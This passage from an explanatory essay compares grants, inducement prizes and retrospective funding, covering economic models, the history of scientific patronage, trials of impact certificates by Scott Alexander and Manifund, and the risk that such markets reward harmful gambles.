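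Even with some early support, coming second can end a project. John Gallagher, an environmental modeller at Trinity College Dublin, was one of the last two contestants for a European Commission prize for cleaner urban air. A large multinational won the entire €3 million, and the work of Gallagher's team eventually stalled for lack of money. The multinational could presumably have absorbed a loss more easily.

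### How much of the economists' case applies to retrospective funding

Azoulay and Li think grants work best when the research is worth more to society than anyone could earn by selling it, and when nobody can say in advance what a solution would look like. The first condition counts against patents. The second counts against inducement prizes, because when ideas are scarce a funder doesn't know what target to set. For example, biologists with a grant from the National Science Foundation found a heat-tolerant bacterium in the hot springs of Yellowstone. Nobody could have set that discovery as a target, because the bacterium's usefulness became clear only in the 1980s, when it made possible the polymerase chain reaction, the standard method of copying DNA.

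Retrospective funding avoids both objections in theory, although the Yellowstone biologists would have waited more than a decade for their money. The economists' points about capital and risk still apply. Azoulay and Li note that junior scientists could not set up laboratories without grants, and that relying on universities for the money would favour those at rich ones. Nearly all scientific apprenticeships in the United States also depend on grants. Sergey Brin was a graduate student on a National Science Foundation fellowship when he and Larry Page designed the search engine that became Google. A student can hardly fund years of training from a payment that might follow some unknown later discovery.

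Carnehl and colleagues add that scientists will accept lower pay for the freedom to choose their own questions. Funders can benefit from this by offering grants, whereas with prizes they have to pay scientists extra for the risk. But Carnehl and colleagues observe that there seems to be no formal economic analysis comparing grants with other ways of funding research. The theory of prizes is much better developed, and the case for grants rests more on particular examples and reasoning borrowed from other kinds of contract.

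*Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation* (Che, Iossa and Rey, 2020) formally analyses a combination of a cash prize and a production contract, though not of a prize and an advance. In its model, a firm tries to invent something, with effort that a public buyer can't observe, and the buyer then chooses a firm to produce it. The buyer can reward the inventor with cash or by favouring it for the production contract. If the buyer can see what production would cost each firm, cash is better, because the contract can then go to the cheapest producer. But when only the firms know their own costs, whoever wins the contract makes some profit anyway. The buyer can give a good inventor a better chance of earning that profit at little cost, because a slight preference changes who wins only when the inventor's costs are close to a rival's. The best scheme therefore relies mainly on the contract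 and adds cash only for especially valuable inventions. Chile and South Korea similarly give firms that propose innovative projects extra points when they bid to carry them out.

This weakens the case for rewarding success with cash alone, but it does little to show who should bear the risk of failure. Che and colleagues assume that nobody minds risk, and the contract comes after the invention, too late to pay for the work. In academic science, the closest equivalent to a production contract is the next grant. The economist Tyler Cowen argues in Marginal Revolution's *How has my thinking on prizes vs. grants evolved?* that a prestigious grant is one of the biggest prizes a scientist can receive. When grants favour researchers with good records, the same money rewards past success and pays for future work, but this doesn't help researchers who have yet to finish a first project.

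### Why paying by outcome can make scientists cautious

Gross and Bergstrom's earlier model, in which judging results encouraged scientists to ask bolder questions, left out money and effort. They added both in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (2024) and found that rewarding results can push scientists towards safe projects.

In their model, scientists choose how risky a project to attempt and how hard to work. The people who hand out jobs, money and prestige see only what scientists publish, so when a project fails, they can't tell whether it was difficult or the scientist was lazy. To make scientists work hard, the community has to give greater rewards to those who publish, but this also punishes anyone who worked hard on an ambitious project that failed.

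In the numerical example, a scientist works at full effort and accepts a risk *r* of having nothing to publish. If the study succeeds, its result is worth *r* on average, so the average output is *r* × (1 − *r*). A project with a 20% risk of failure yields 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and one with a 50% risk yields 0.25, the highest possible. If the community could see how hard people worked, it would pay every diligent scientist the same whether or not the project succeeded, and everyone would choose the 50% risk.

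When effort is hidden, someone who cared only about scientific progress could still reach the maximum output of 0.25 by giving very large rewards for major discoveries and little for minor ones. But scientists dislike risking their livelihoods, and this would leave them worse off. Since they largely set their profession's rewards, through hiring, promotion and peer review, they choose a more even distribution. They then take fewer risks and work a little less, and output falls to about 0.203, nearly a fifth below the maximum.

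A wealthy retrospective funder from outside the profession could tie rewards to results more steeply than scientists will choose to themselves. It would probably get riskier research, but would have to pay enough to keep people in the field after a run of bad luck. Grants avoid this problem only if the funder forgives failure. Gross and Bergstrom point out that many funders run programmes for high-risk research and then ask applicants what their earlier grants produced, which makes funding depend on outcomes again.

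The result is suggestive, but Gross and Bergstrom prove it only for the case where effort affects the chance of publishing and not the quality of the publication. For the more realistic case, they rely on a numerical example. In their model, all scientists are identical and each attempts one study. A scientist with twenty projects over a career could offset failures with successes, as a funder does.

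Giving researchers more security also seems to change their work only slightly. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked professors across the United States how a hypothetical grant of random size and length would alter their work. Longer grants made them more willing to pursue risky projects, but only if they had tenure. Changing a grant's size or length by 15% to 30% moved the probability of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. The tenure result fits the idea that people take risks when their livelihood is safe, and it suggests that a three-year grant doesn't provide that safety.

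### Duplicated effort and secrecy

A prize can attract too many researchers as well as too few. Suppose two researchers like A, both rich enough to care only about averages, work separately on the same problem. Each has a 50% chance of success, so at least one succeeds 75% of the time. Together they produce $225,000 of value on average for $200,000 of work, a gain of $25,000. One researcher alone would produce a gain of $50,000. The second adds only $75,000 of value for $100,000 of work, because half of the time the first would have succeeded anyway.

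If they have equal chances of finishing first when both succeed, each wins the prize 37.5% of the time, so both will enter for any prize above about $267,000. A prize of $300,000, the full value of success, would lead a lone researcher to the right decision, but here it attracts one researcher too many. A grantmaker who saw both proposals could fund just one. Funding both would be right if success were worth $500,000, because the second attempt would then add $125,000 in expected value, which is more than it costs.

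Competitors also have reason to hide what they know. Azoulay and Li describe *priority races*, in which teams rush to publish the same discovery first and often keep their work secret until they do. Carnehl and colleagues cite evidence from structural biology, the study of the shapes of biological molecules, that scientists finish projects faster but do them less well when the projects have more potential for recognition. But these scientists were mostly racing for credit rather than prize money, and grants already support their field, so grants don't eliminate racing. Grants may still reduce it, because professors in Myers and Tham's survey said that larger and longer grants would make them less concerned with speed, which suggests that scientists race partly to secure their next funding.

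Rewards can also encourage inventors to disclose their methods. Works in Progress argues that Parliament wanted the longitude reward to draw out methods that inventors would otherwise have kept secret. In 1740 Parliament bought a secret directly, paying Joanna Stephens £5,000 for the recipe of her remedy for bladder stones. More recently, the Vesuvius Challenge, launched in 2023 to read scrolls charred by the eruption of AD 79, gave small awards for partial advances on condition that the winners published their code. Everyone on the team that won the $700,000 grand prize had already won some of these smaller awards. Paying for partial advances reduces secrecy and gives entrants some money before the contest ends.

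### How grants displaced prizes

Prizes were a common way to fund basic research in the eighteenth century, and grants were rare. By the late twentieth century, the reverse was true. Many historians of science treat this change as progress. The economist Robin Hanson suspected it happened because different people were giving out the money, and he tested the idea in *Patterns of Patronage* (1998).

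Hanson used a historian's survey of 135 scientific societies of the eighteenth century. A society counted as paying for results if it gave prizes or medals, and as paying for effort if it supported salaried researchers, pensions or expeditions. Of these societies, 32 paid only for results, 5 only for effort, 15 for both and 83 for neither. Hanson then applied a logit model, a statistical method for predicting which category a case belongs to, to the 91 societies with enough data. The predictors were how much of a society's activity was scientific, how many patrons it had, how many of them were national or provincial governments, and how many were governments without a single ruler.

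Support from national or provincial governments made a society significantly more likely to pay only for effort, and a stronger focus on science made it less likely to pay only for results. Hanson then applied the model to the usual situation today, a purely scientific body funded by a large, non-autocratic government. If such a body paid for either results or effort, the model gave an 83% chance that it would pay only for effort. With a private patron, the chance fell to 4.5%. Eighteenth-century patterns thus seemed to predict modern practice, even though only five of the societies had followed that practice.

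Hanson's explanation was that grants gave the leaders of scientific societies more control over the money, and that governments without a strong ruler were less able to resist their lobbying. In 1831, for example, the founder of the British Association for the Advancement of Science planned prize competitions, but the association's leaders set up grants instead, and most of the money went repeatedly to the same ten insiders. In France, Baron de Montyon's will of 1820 endowed two large annual prizes, one for making industrial processes healthier and one for improving medicine. The Academy of Sciences got royal permission to depart from the will and spent part of the money on its journal and on grants, which it called prizes to avoid legal trouble. KEI's *Robin Hanson on "Why Grants Won Over Prizes in Science"* (2007), an account of a later talk, adds that outsiders tended to favour prizes,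 while established scientists preferred grants because they could use their influence to get them.

These stories support Hanson's explanation better than the statistics do. The model classified 59 of the 91 societies correctly, or 65%. Guessing "neither" for all of the original 135 would have been right 61% of the time. Only nine societies had a non-autocratic government as patron. Five of them paid only for results, and two paid only for effort. The 83% appears only after the model adjusts for these societies' other characteristics. Hanson also had to assume that patrons shaped how societies spent money, rather than that societies attracted patrons who liked how they spent it.

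Defenders of grants have the simpler explanation that fewer people could work first and be paid later as research became a profession and equipment became more expensive. Azoulay and Li report that the French Academy wanted to help promising researchers who were not yet established, and that its informal grants apparently avoided corruption. In Britain, the Royal Society's government grants supported 938 scientists between 1849 and 1914, although most went to the society's own members in and around London. Hanson accepts that the need for capital and the risk to researchers are among the stronger arguments for grants.

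Hanson's main statistical finding also fits this explanation. A national government can spread its losses over far more projects than a private donor or a town can, so paying in advance should cost it the least. Comparing governments with and without a single ruler would separate lobbying from efficient risk-bearing, because an autocrat can resist lobbyists better but has no obvious advantage in absorbing losses. That difference was not statistically significant. Hanson mentions that grants may have been the better institution, and that the governments that chose them may have cared more about the public interest.

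## The case for letting investors carry the risk: impact certificates and their trials

An investor could supply the money that researcher A lacks, and bear the loss if the project fails, in return for impact certificates.

Scott Alexander's *Impact Markets* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) describes a hypothetical founder with a $1 million plan to cure malaria in Senegal. Charitable foundations turn the plan down, but investors who know biotechnology think it will work and fund it by buying all its impact certificates for $1 million. If the project succeeds, it does $5 million of good, and a foundation pays the investors $5 million for the certificates. If it fails, the certificates are worthless. The foundation only has to check that malaria is gone, while the investors have to forecast whether the plan will work. They have reason to forecast carefully because they are risking their own money.

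### Assurance contracts and prize pots

Few investors can put up $1 million alone, so the founder would probably sell many small certificates. But suppose the first $500,000 is needed to build a medicine factory. If investors buy only $400,000 of certificates, the factory can't be built and they lose their money, so nobody wants to buy first. An *assurance contract* solves this. Each investor agrees to pay only if the pledges add up to the full $1 million, as in a Kickstarter campaign.

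Projects that can expand need a further rule, and Alexander proposes selling separate certificates for each plan. Suppose the founder wants another $9 million to cure malaria across West Africa, and one investor believes in the Senegal plan but not the larger one. If both plans share one set of certificates, that investor might buy the first $1 million and others the rest. If Senegal succeeds and the expansion fails, the $5 million payment is split across all $10 million of certificates. The first investor was right about both plans but gets back only $500,000 of the $1 million.

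Investors also have to guess how much the retrospective funder will spend. With a fixed pot of $1 million, their returns depend on how much other people invest. They break even on average if they buy $1 million of certificates in total, but get back only a tenth of their money if they buy $10 million. The funder could cap total investment at the size of the pot, but then it could not pay full value if every project did well.

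A large foundation could instead keep an open pot and pay for every project that was good enough. Investors would then depend on one buyer's opinions. If the foundation appointed a more cautious director or lost interest in malaria, certificates would lose value even though the projects were as good as before. Alexander's ideal is many funders with open pots, so that no single funder matters much. Buterin suggests a *funding floor* to stop a dominant buyer from playing sellers off against one another. The funder announces what it thinks the whole project is worth and buys any share at that valuation.

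### How well an investor has to judge researcher A

An investor with many projects needs little or no risk premium, but does want a return. Suppose an investor wants 10% and recognises that A has a 50% chance of success. The work costs $100,000, so the certificates have to bring in $110,000 on average, and the prize has to be at least

$110,000 ÷ 0.5 = $220,000.

The cautious A with $150,000 in savings needed $400,000, more than the $300,000 that success is worth. With the investor, the project can go ahead, and the funder pays $110,000 on average for something worth $150,000.

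But an investor who can't tell A from B has to assume the average 30% chance of success, and so needs a prize of about $367,000, which is again more than success is worth. The original prize kept B out because B would have had to risk $100,000. When someone else puts up the money, B is as keen to sell certificates as A, and the investor has to tell them apart, just as a grantmaker reading proposals does.

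The investor's judgement doesn't have to be perfect:

| Share of the investor's projects that are like A | Average chance of success | Smallest prize that returns 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (choosing at random) | 30% | about $367,000 |
| 67% | about 37% | $300,000 |
| 85% | 44% | $250,000 |
| 100% | 50% | $220,000 |

At the highest prize the funder can justify, the investor has to pick A two times out of three. A grantmaker with the same skill could give grants instead, and would break even by picking A 58% of the time because it needs no return on its money. Investors therefore improve on grants only if they judge projects better or more cheaply than the funder does.

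Alexander assumes in his example that the investor picks charities better than the foundation does. A quarter of malaria charities succeed, each costs $1 million, and each success does $5 million of good. A foundation that can't tell them apart spends $4 million per success. An investor who picks winners half the time spends $2 million, so both gain if the foundation buys a successful charity's certificate for between $2 million and $4 million. If the investor picked no better than the foundation, there would be no gain to share.

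Local knowledge might give investors this advantage. Alexander points out that a donor who wants to fight disease can't easily consult all the world's epidemiologists. In a market, people who know something useful can choose to invest, and everyone else can stay out. A colleague may know that A is careful and B is not. But that colleague may have no more money to invest than A does, so the market needs people with both knowledge and capital, or investors who know whom to ask.

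### Founders who keep a share

A founder who keeps some of the certificates has a stake in the result, but this deters B only if B has to give something up to keep them. B would still accept a full salary plus a quarter of a prize that will probably never be paid.

Suppose the $100,000 includes a salary that the researcher could earn elsewhere, and the researcher gives up $20,000 of that salary for a quarter of a $250,000 prize. That share is worth $31,250 on average to A but only $6,250 to B, so A accepts and B refuses. The investor pays $80,000 for certificates worth $93,750 on average, a return of about 17%. Even the cautious A would agree, because A would end up with $130,000 or $192,500, and 130,000 × 192,500 is more than 150,000².

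A's incentive to work hard is harder to preserve, because A gains less from a success as the investor takes over more of the loss. The tedious checking, which A would do only for $15,000 or more, adds $25,000 to the average value of the prize. With a quarter share, A gets $6,250 of that and skips the checking, so the chance of success falls to 40%. The investor's certificates are then worth $75,000, less than they cost. A would need to keep at least 60% to make the checking worthwhile, and an investor who wanted a 10% return would then pay less than half the cost of the work.

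Alexander concedes that certificate holders could sue a founder for outright embezzlement but could do little about one who loses interest. He rightly adds that grantmakers already face this risk, but payment for results was supposed to remove it.

### Who should keep the gain

If A sells all the certificates for $100,000 and the prize is $250,000, the investor expects a 25% return. If several investors recognise A, they could bid the price up to about $114,000 and still expect 10%, leaving A with an extra $14,000. Alexander could not decide whether founders should be allowed to profit this way.

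The argument for letting founders profit is that it would draw more people into charitable work, including some who would otherwise start ordinary businesses. But their profit comes from money the funder could have used to help other people. If founders sell half of their certificates to cover their costs and keep the other half, a funder has to pay twice the cost of the project for investors to break even. If founders keep three quarters, the funder has to pay four times the cost. Alexander mentions an AI safety researcher whom foundations might value at $10 million a year but who earns an ordinary six-figure salary. A successful impact market could multiply that researcher's pay more than tenfold without producing any more research.

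Forbidding founders to profit passes the gain to the first investors, not back to the funder. If everyone knows a project is worth $5 million but it sells its certificates for the $1 million it needs, whoever buys first collects the difference without contributing any judgement.

Alexander's compromise is to have investors compete by accepting smaller shares. If one offers the $1 million for 25% of the certificates and another offers it for 21%, the second wins. When the foundation values the success at $5 million, the winner receives $1.05 million. The founder keeps the other 79% as a mark of credit but can't sell it, so the foundation doesn't have to pay for it. Alexander called this a hack, partly because founders would have no financial reason to care how large a share they kept. He considered paying them 1% of its value, which would do very little to encourage tedious checking.

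Founders keep the career rewards of their work even if they sell all their certificates. A biologist who cures malaria may be offered a professorship at Harvard, and that offer can't be transferred to the investor who owns the certificates.

### The 2023 mini-grants

In March 2023 Alexander and Manifold Markets, a prediction-market website, began a trial with small forecasting projects. They promised at least $20,000 in retrospective payments after six months. A lawyer had advised Alexander that impact certificates counted as unregistered securities, so only accredited investors, roughly people earning more than $200,000 a year, could buy them. These investors put $33,220 into 18 projects.

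Astral Codex Ten reported the results that October. Five judges valued each project, and the organisers offered to buy its certificates at the median valuation. At those prices, only one project made money for its investors. In that project, a teacher at the University of Maryland had planned workshops on rationality and effective altruism for about ten students, and sixty came. One investor had paid $300 for all the certificates. The judges valued the project at $7,500, which was 25 times the investment, and the whole gain went to the investor because the teacher had kept no share.

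Alexander and Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifold, then raised their offers for two other projects they especially liked, a forecasting tournament for students and an app that calculates how much to bet. This brought the number of profitable projects to three. The tournament's founder had kept 22% and earned $2,024, while the app's founder had kept 25% and earned $2,300. The organisers judged that the $33,220 had produced between $21,125 and $31,125 of value.

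Only three of the 18 projects made a profit, which is a poor result, and even that overstates how well the investors did, because the buyers raised two of the prices afterwards. Chen had also invested in the betting app, judged it and helped pay for it, and the app was made for Manifold's own website. This did not much trouble Alexander in a trial where Chen was, on balance, giving money away, but it would be a serious conflict of interest in a larger market.

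The investors' choices disappointed Alexander more than their losses did. They put the most money, $8,000, into a project to subsidise bets on Polymarket, another prediction market. The project went as planned, but the judges could not see what it added to the many similar markets already there.

Nobody invested in the Base Rate Times, a website that presents forecasts in the style of a newspaper. Its founder built it with his own money, and the organisers later valued it at $6,000, which would have made it one of the most successful projects in the trial. Investors may still have been right to pass, because the founder had valued the whole project at $20,000 and anyone who bought at that price would have lost most of their money. Alexander points out that a normal grant could have paid what the site cost to build without anyone having to agree on what it was worth.

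Another project tried to build an impact market for investigative journalism in India. One judge valued it at $50,000, more than twice what the other judges gave all 18 projects combined, but the median valuation was $1,000. The project was unfinished, so the judges still had to forecast its success. Alexander offered its founder and main investor a choice between $1,000 now and up to $10,000 later if it succeeded.

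Alexander gave the trial four out of ten. It had shown that people would buy certificates and that the organisers could run the market without anyone cheating them. Manifund, the charity that Manifold set up to run it, gave its 2023 certificate programme seven out of ten.

### Essays and community projects

Manifund then tried certificates on other kinds of work. Between November 2023 and February 2024, the Manifold Community Fund paid $16,000 to 12 projects that were useful to Manifold's users. This time the judges made offers every month so that founders and investors would not have to wait until the end. Nobody accepted an offer before the final round, because each offer covered only the work done so far, while the certificates also included a claim on future work. The judges grew tired of the work, and the last evaluations came a month late.

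Manifund also added an automated trader so investors could buy and sell certificates at any time. People who thought a project was overpriced could not bet against it unless they already owned certificates, and prices stayed too high. According to Manifund, the best projects received no money from investors, so a simple prize would have worked just as well.

Essay contests did no better. The newsletter ChinaTalk offered $6,000 in prizes for bold predictions about China, and Manifund let writers sell shares in their possible winnings. No investors took an interest, and the writers found the idea confusing. Manifund had earlier tried this with a contest on AI run by the foundation Open Philanthropy, but none of the 12 entries Manifund lists for that round won. Writing an essay takes time but little money, so these writers had little need for investors.

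### The 2024 round

The largest trial came in March 2024. Alexander's grants programme, ACX Grants, had received 351 proposals and gave $1.35 million directly to 33 of them. Applicants he turned down could offer certificates to investors instead. About 140 qualified and expressed interest, but Astral Codex Ten reported that only 44 had completed the paperwork by the launch.

To avoid the securities rules, Manifund opened the round to everyone but paid returns only in money that investors could donate to other charities. Manifold Markets' *ACX Grants 2 Pitch to Retro Funders* had appealed for buyers outside effective altruism, in fields such as biology and social science. The final list had five buyers. Two of them, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, support work on the long-term future, including AI safety. The others were the Animal Welfare Fund, the Effective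 Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which supports the movement itself, and the next round of ACX Grants.

These funders were to judge finished projects by the standards they applied to proposals, with an adjustment for risk. Munn (2024), in *Retro funder profile & Manifund team recs*, quotes Alexander's example of a conference on AI safety. If a fund would have given the proposal $20,000 and thought it had a 50% chance of going well, it should pay $40,000 if it does. An investor who buys all the certificates for $20,000 and agrees with the fund's estimate expects to break even. One with good reason to believe the chance is 80% expects $32,000 back. The rule therefore rewards investors only for knowing more than the funder, which is the purpose of an impact market.

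It works less well when founders keep a large share. Investors put about $50,000 into 12 projects at a total valuation of about $200,000, so founders kept roughly three quarters of the certificates. Investors would break even only if retrospective funders valued the results at about $200,000, four times what the investors had paid. Alexander had warned of this multiple in 2022. The investors were also choosing from proposals that he had already declined to fund at cost, and Manifund acknowledged that most of the obviously good ones were gone.

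Half of the money went to one project, *Convert a hybrid car to chip wood and generate electricity*, which proposed running a hybrid car on gas from heated wood chips if a disaster cut off electricity over a large area. David Denkenberger, an engineer who studies how people could survive global catastrophes, raised $25,100 for it, nearly all in a single purchase, and kept 74.9% of the certificates. For safety reasons, the team bought an ordinary petrol car and did not build the device that makes the gas, but they used the car to drive a wood chipper and a generator.

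A judge would have to decide how much of the original aim this achieved. Alexander had turned the project down because he doubted that survivors would hear of the method, and that doubt would remain even if the car had worked perfectly. He had also said he would not buy certificates he valued at less than half their starting price. At that price, the whole project was valued at $100,042, so he would have to think it worth about $50,000 before the investors received anything.

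There were few other investors. Halfway through the round, Manifund recruited 24 people to each invest $500 of a donor's money, and the donor gave one of them another $5,000 after reading his comments on the projects. In all, the recruits allocated about $17,000. Founders liked their questions and advice, and most of the investors who answered a survey enjoyed the work. But they were risking someone else's money and could not keep any profit, and some disliked being asked to seek a profit. Manifund concluded in May 2024 that it had still not found a case where certificates led to better funding decisions.

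### Whether the 2024 funders paid

Munn wrote in March 2024 that the five funders would award prizes "a year from now", but Manifund's *ACX Grants 2024* (2024) says only that funders had expressed interest in doing so.

In mid-2025 Alexander was still unsure how to judge the finished projects. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions For Future ACX Grants Rounds* calls the promise to judge them by the same standards as proposals underspecified, because a finished project has a record that a proposal lacks. He considered asking experts to guess what each result was worth. He also considered disguising finished projects as new proposals to see whether the experts would fund them, but could not think of a way to do it.

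That October, Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) announced 42 new grants and added that Alexander had not "gotten to the impact certificates yet". There appears to be no public record that any of the five funders has since paid for a 2024 certificate. Denkenberger had said he would apply to ACX Grants to sell his project, but in December 2026 his Manifund account still showed only the original investment and its withdrawal.

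Private payments are possible, and Alexander may yet buy some certificates. Even so, investors who expected a decision after one year have waited more than two and a half. The founders got their money at the start, so the investors have borne the delay, as designed. But the next investors will remember it and would be sensible to demand a higher return or stay away.

### Ordinary companies, and the argument from scale

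By 2026 Manifund had given up on proving the idea through small trials. It judged that certificates were not worth their complexity at that scale, because few people can assess a project the way a good early investor would, and those people are hard to coordinate. That year it proposed a conference session on the future of impact markets, and nobody signed up, even though Christiano and Alexander were speaking at the conference.

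Manifund now thinks that ordinary companies could provide many of the benefits of impact certificates. A researcher could set up a company and sell shares in it to small charitable funders who like the project. If the research succeeded, a large funder could pay the company a prize or buy the early investors' shares at a higher price. Company law already settles who owns what and how founders can be paid, so nobody would have to invent a new kind of asset.

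Shares also work better than certificates when a team changes its plans. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* describes a team that received a grant for statistical methods in clinical trials, then switched to research on how AI systems work. A certificate for the clinical trials project might have become worthless, while a shareholder would still have owned part of whatever the team did next.

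Alexander has been wary of investing in companies himself. Venture capitalists already look for promising ones, so those that come to a charity may be ones they have rejected. Some could still deserve support if they do enough good to make up for weaker profits. Holding shares would require legal work and specialist knowledge, and might make a charity reluctant to fund a competitor. But a donor to a non-profit laboratory that later becomes a company gets nothing, while those who invest after the change may make a fortune.

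A company doesn't help an investor tell A from B, and it still needs someone to pay for research that has no customers. Much AI safety research is also done by non-profits, which can't sell shares. Manifund therefore hasn't abandoned certificates. It plans demonstrations with imaginary money, in which it would publish its calculations of how much good different funders and organisations have done. It hopes donors will come to trust these calculations.

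Manifund also still believes that markets are the best way to coordinate philanthropy on a large scale. Part of the argument is that the cost of studying a project matters less when the project is larger. If an investor spends $2,000 worth of time on this, that is more than six times what the Maryland workshops raised but only 2% of the cost of A's research. Manifund thinks language models could reduce the cost further. Larger sums might also attract professional investors, who had no reason to look at a market worth $50,000. None of the trials was big enough to test this. A larger market would also be of little use to investors if its retrospective funders took as long to pay as those of 2024.

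## The objection that rewards without penalties encourage harmful work

In the examples so far, a failed project has only wasted money, but some research can do much more harm. A virus can escape from a laboratory, and a paper meant to make AI systems safer can show readers how to build more dangerous ones.

*Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (Givoli and Cotton-Barratt, 2022) argues that impact markets would encourage people to take on projects that risk doing harm. A certificate is worth nothing whether the project ended in disaster or had no effect, so investors who care only about money will treat the two outcomes alike. They may even pay a high price for a project that everyone expects to do harm, because it might turn out well. Givoli and Cotton-Barratt say that Ryan Carey was probably the first to point this out. They call it *distribution mismatch*,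 a term they take from Drescher, who was building an impact market with two colleagues. The mismatch is between an investor's possible returns, which can't be worse than losing the stake, and the project's possible effects, which can be far worse than nothing.

### A harmful gamble that pays its owner

Suppose a project costs $100,000. It has a 30% chance of doing $1 million of good and a 70% chance of doing $2 million of harm. A retrospective funder will pay $400,000 if it goes well. Leaving aside the cost, its average effect on the world is

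0.3 × $1,000,000 − 0.7 × $2,000,000 = −$1,100,000.

The owner, who could be a researcher or an investor, expects to gain

0.3 × $400,000 − $100,000 = $20,000.

The owner would expect exactly the same gain if failure were harmless:

| Project | Average effect on the world, before costs | Owner's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 30% chance of success, failure harmless | $300,000 | $20,000 |
| 30% chance of success, failure does $2 million of harm | −$1,100,000 | $20,000 |
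| 31% chance of success, failure does $2 million of harm | −$1,070,000 | $24,000 |

The last row shows that the problem affects how people work as well as which projects they choose. Suppose safety precautions make failure harmless but slow the work, and dropping them would raise the chance of success from 30% to 31%. On average, dropping them gains the owner $4,000 and costs everyone else more than $1.3 million.

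The screening condition *p* × *P* ≥ *c* kept out researcher B, whose project was unlikely to succeed, but it doesn't keep out this project because it has no term for harm. If ten people try gambles like this one, about three succeed, and the funder pays $1.2 million for $3 million of good. The other seven do $14 million of harm, but the funder may not notice because nobody asks it to pay for those projects.

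This problem can arise without a market, since a researcher who spends savings pursuing an ordinary prize also loses only those savings if the work hurts other people. Drescher regards an impact market as a kind of prize contest. But a market brings in investors' money, so more people can afford to gamble, and it lets them hope for payment from funders who have not yet appeared.

An impact market can finance a project that nobody expects to do more good than harm. Grants can pay for harmful work too, and Givoli and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that this takes only one mistaken funder, but that funder has to expect the project to be good on balance.

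### Why AI and virology are the worst cases

Most ventures that do harm show some sign of it. In the discussion under the post, one commenter observes that start-ups usually expand an activity if it goes well and stop if it goes badly, and that people they hurt can sue. The commenter worries more about work whose effects last even if nobody continues it. For example, an escaped virus keeps spreading after the laboratory closes, and a published idea for building more powerful AI remains available.

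Givoli and Cotton-Barratt are most concerned about *existential risks* created by people, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The dangers they list include experiments in machine learning or virology, publicity that draws attention to hazardous information, and work that intensifies competition between AI companies. They also list projects to expand the effective altruism movement, which can backfire.

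It is often hard to tell whether such work helps. According to another comment, most projects with a substantial chance of preventing an existential catastrophe also have a substantial chance of causing one. That may be too pessimistic, and one of Drescher's colleagues replied that a significant fraction of these projects are close to reliably good. But the objection requires only that some projects have very large possible benefits and harms, since those projects offer the largest payments for success.

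Rewards could also create a new motive for harmful work. Someone with an insight that would speed up AI development can start a company, but can't easily make a fortune by publishing the insight in a blog post. A rich retrospective funder who admired the post could pay them a fortune for it.

### Refusing to reward lucky gambles

Drescher's main remedy is *attributed impact*, which values finished work at what it achieved or at what a sensible observer would have expected beforehand, whichever is lower. The gamble in the example had an expected value of −$1.1 million, so the funder pays nothing even if it succeeds. The owner would then be certain to lose $100,000, so the owner doesn't start.

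Taken literally, this rule would also stop good projects. Researcher A's project was worth $150,000 on average. If the funder never pays more than that, A expects at most $75,000 for $100,000 of work. In general, the rule limits the payment to *p* × *V*, and the owner receives it only with probability *p*, so the average payment can't exceed *p*² × *V*.

The funder can avoid this by using the forecast as a test instead of a ceiling, refusing to pay for anything that looked harmful in advance and otherwise paying for the result. Drescher's short version of the rule, that impact must look good and "non-risky" before the work begins, is closer to such a test. The pricing rule for the 2024 certificates has a similar effect, because it starts from what a fund would have given the proposal, and a harmful proposal would have received nothing.

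After a success, the funder still has to work out how dangerous the project looked beforehand, and hindsight bias will make a lucky gamble look sensible. The funder doesn't have to be right every time. With a payment of $400,000, the owner in the example loses money on average if the funder refuses to reward more than one lucky gamble in six. If the funder pays the full $1 million that a success is worth, it has to refuse more than two in three. The more the funder pays, the better it has to be at judging danger.

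Owners might also start with a safe project and add a dangerous part later. Drescher replies that the certificate describes the original project, so it would not cover the addition. This works for a certificate in a particular paper, but a certificate in a new organisation could cover almost anything the organisation decides to do. Drescher agrees that organisations are a bad fit for certificates and prefers papers, articles and books. Another participant in the discussion, who had defended impact markets, came to accept the objection and suggested that owners publish their plans before they start. A funder could then judge the original plan without relying on the owner's later account of it.

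### Why the least careful funder sets the price

A careful funder's refusal to pay matters only if every other funder also refuses. Givoli and Cotton-Barratt point out that a certificate's price depends on the most that any future funder will pay for it. If nine funders would refuse to pay for the gamble and a tenth would pay $400,000, the owner can still sell to the tenth.

Even ten careful funders can be a problem. Suppose each has a 20% chance of mistaking a lucky gamble for a sensible project. If there is only one funder, the owner expects to receive just $24,000 and stays out. If there are ten, and they make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one will pay is

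1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

The owner needs only about an 83% chance of payment to break even, so the gamble is profitable again.

Having many funders, as in Alexander's ideal market, would therefore protect harmful projects as well as good ones. An investor doesn't need to know who the careless buyer will be. OpenAI is a hypothetical example in the discussion under the post, which doesn't claim that it has done harm. If investors saw a 10% chance that some future funder would pay $1 billion for OpenAI's certificates, they might have paid $100 million for them when it was founded, even if everybody at the time thought founding it was a mistake.

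Drescher doubts that many investors would put much money into a project just because an enthusiastic buyer might turn up one day. The trials so far support this. The 2024 round attracted little money even with five named buyers, so a large market that relies on unknown buyers seems a long way off. Such a market would be more plausible if retrospective funders had been spending billions of dollars for years.

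### Making the owner pay for harm

The other approach is to add the missing penalty. In the discussion, a commenter called Harsimony proposed that owners post *collateral*, a deposit that they forfeit if a retrospective funder decides the project did more harm than good. In the example, the owner expects to gain $20,000 and has a 70% chance of losing the deposit. Any deposit above

$20,000 ÷ 0.7 ≈ $28,600

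makes the gamble unprofitable. This is tiny compared with $2 million of harm, because it only has to cancel the owner's expected profit. If success paid $1 million, the deposit would have to exceed about $286,000.

The funder can't calculate these figures because it doesn't know the chances, and the owner may be wrong about them too. An owner who mistakenly believes the project has a 60% chance of going well expects to gain $140,000, so only a deposit of more than $350,000 would deter that owner. Overconfident owners are the most likely to go ahead, and other people bear the loss, whereas researcher B bore the loss from being overconfident.

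A large deposit would deter good projects too. Researcher A already has trouble finding $100,000 for the work. Harsimony suggested starting with small deposits and raising them until few harmful projects remain. That could work for minor harms, but nobody should use trial and error to find the right deposit for experiments on dangerous viruses. Instead of requiring a deposit, a funder could also punish researchers for harmful work by paying them less for their other, successful projects. This works only on researchers who have other successful projects.

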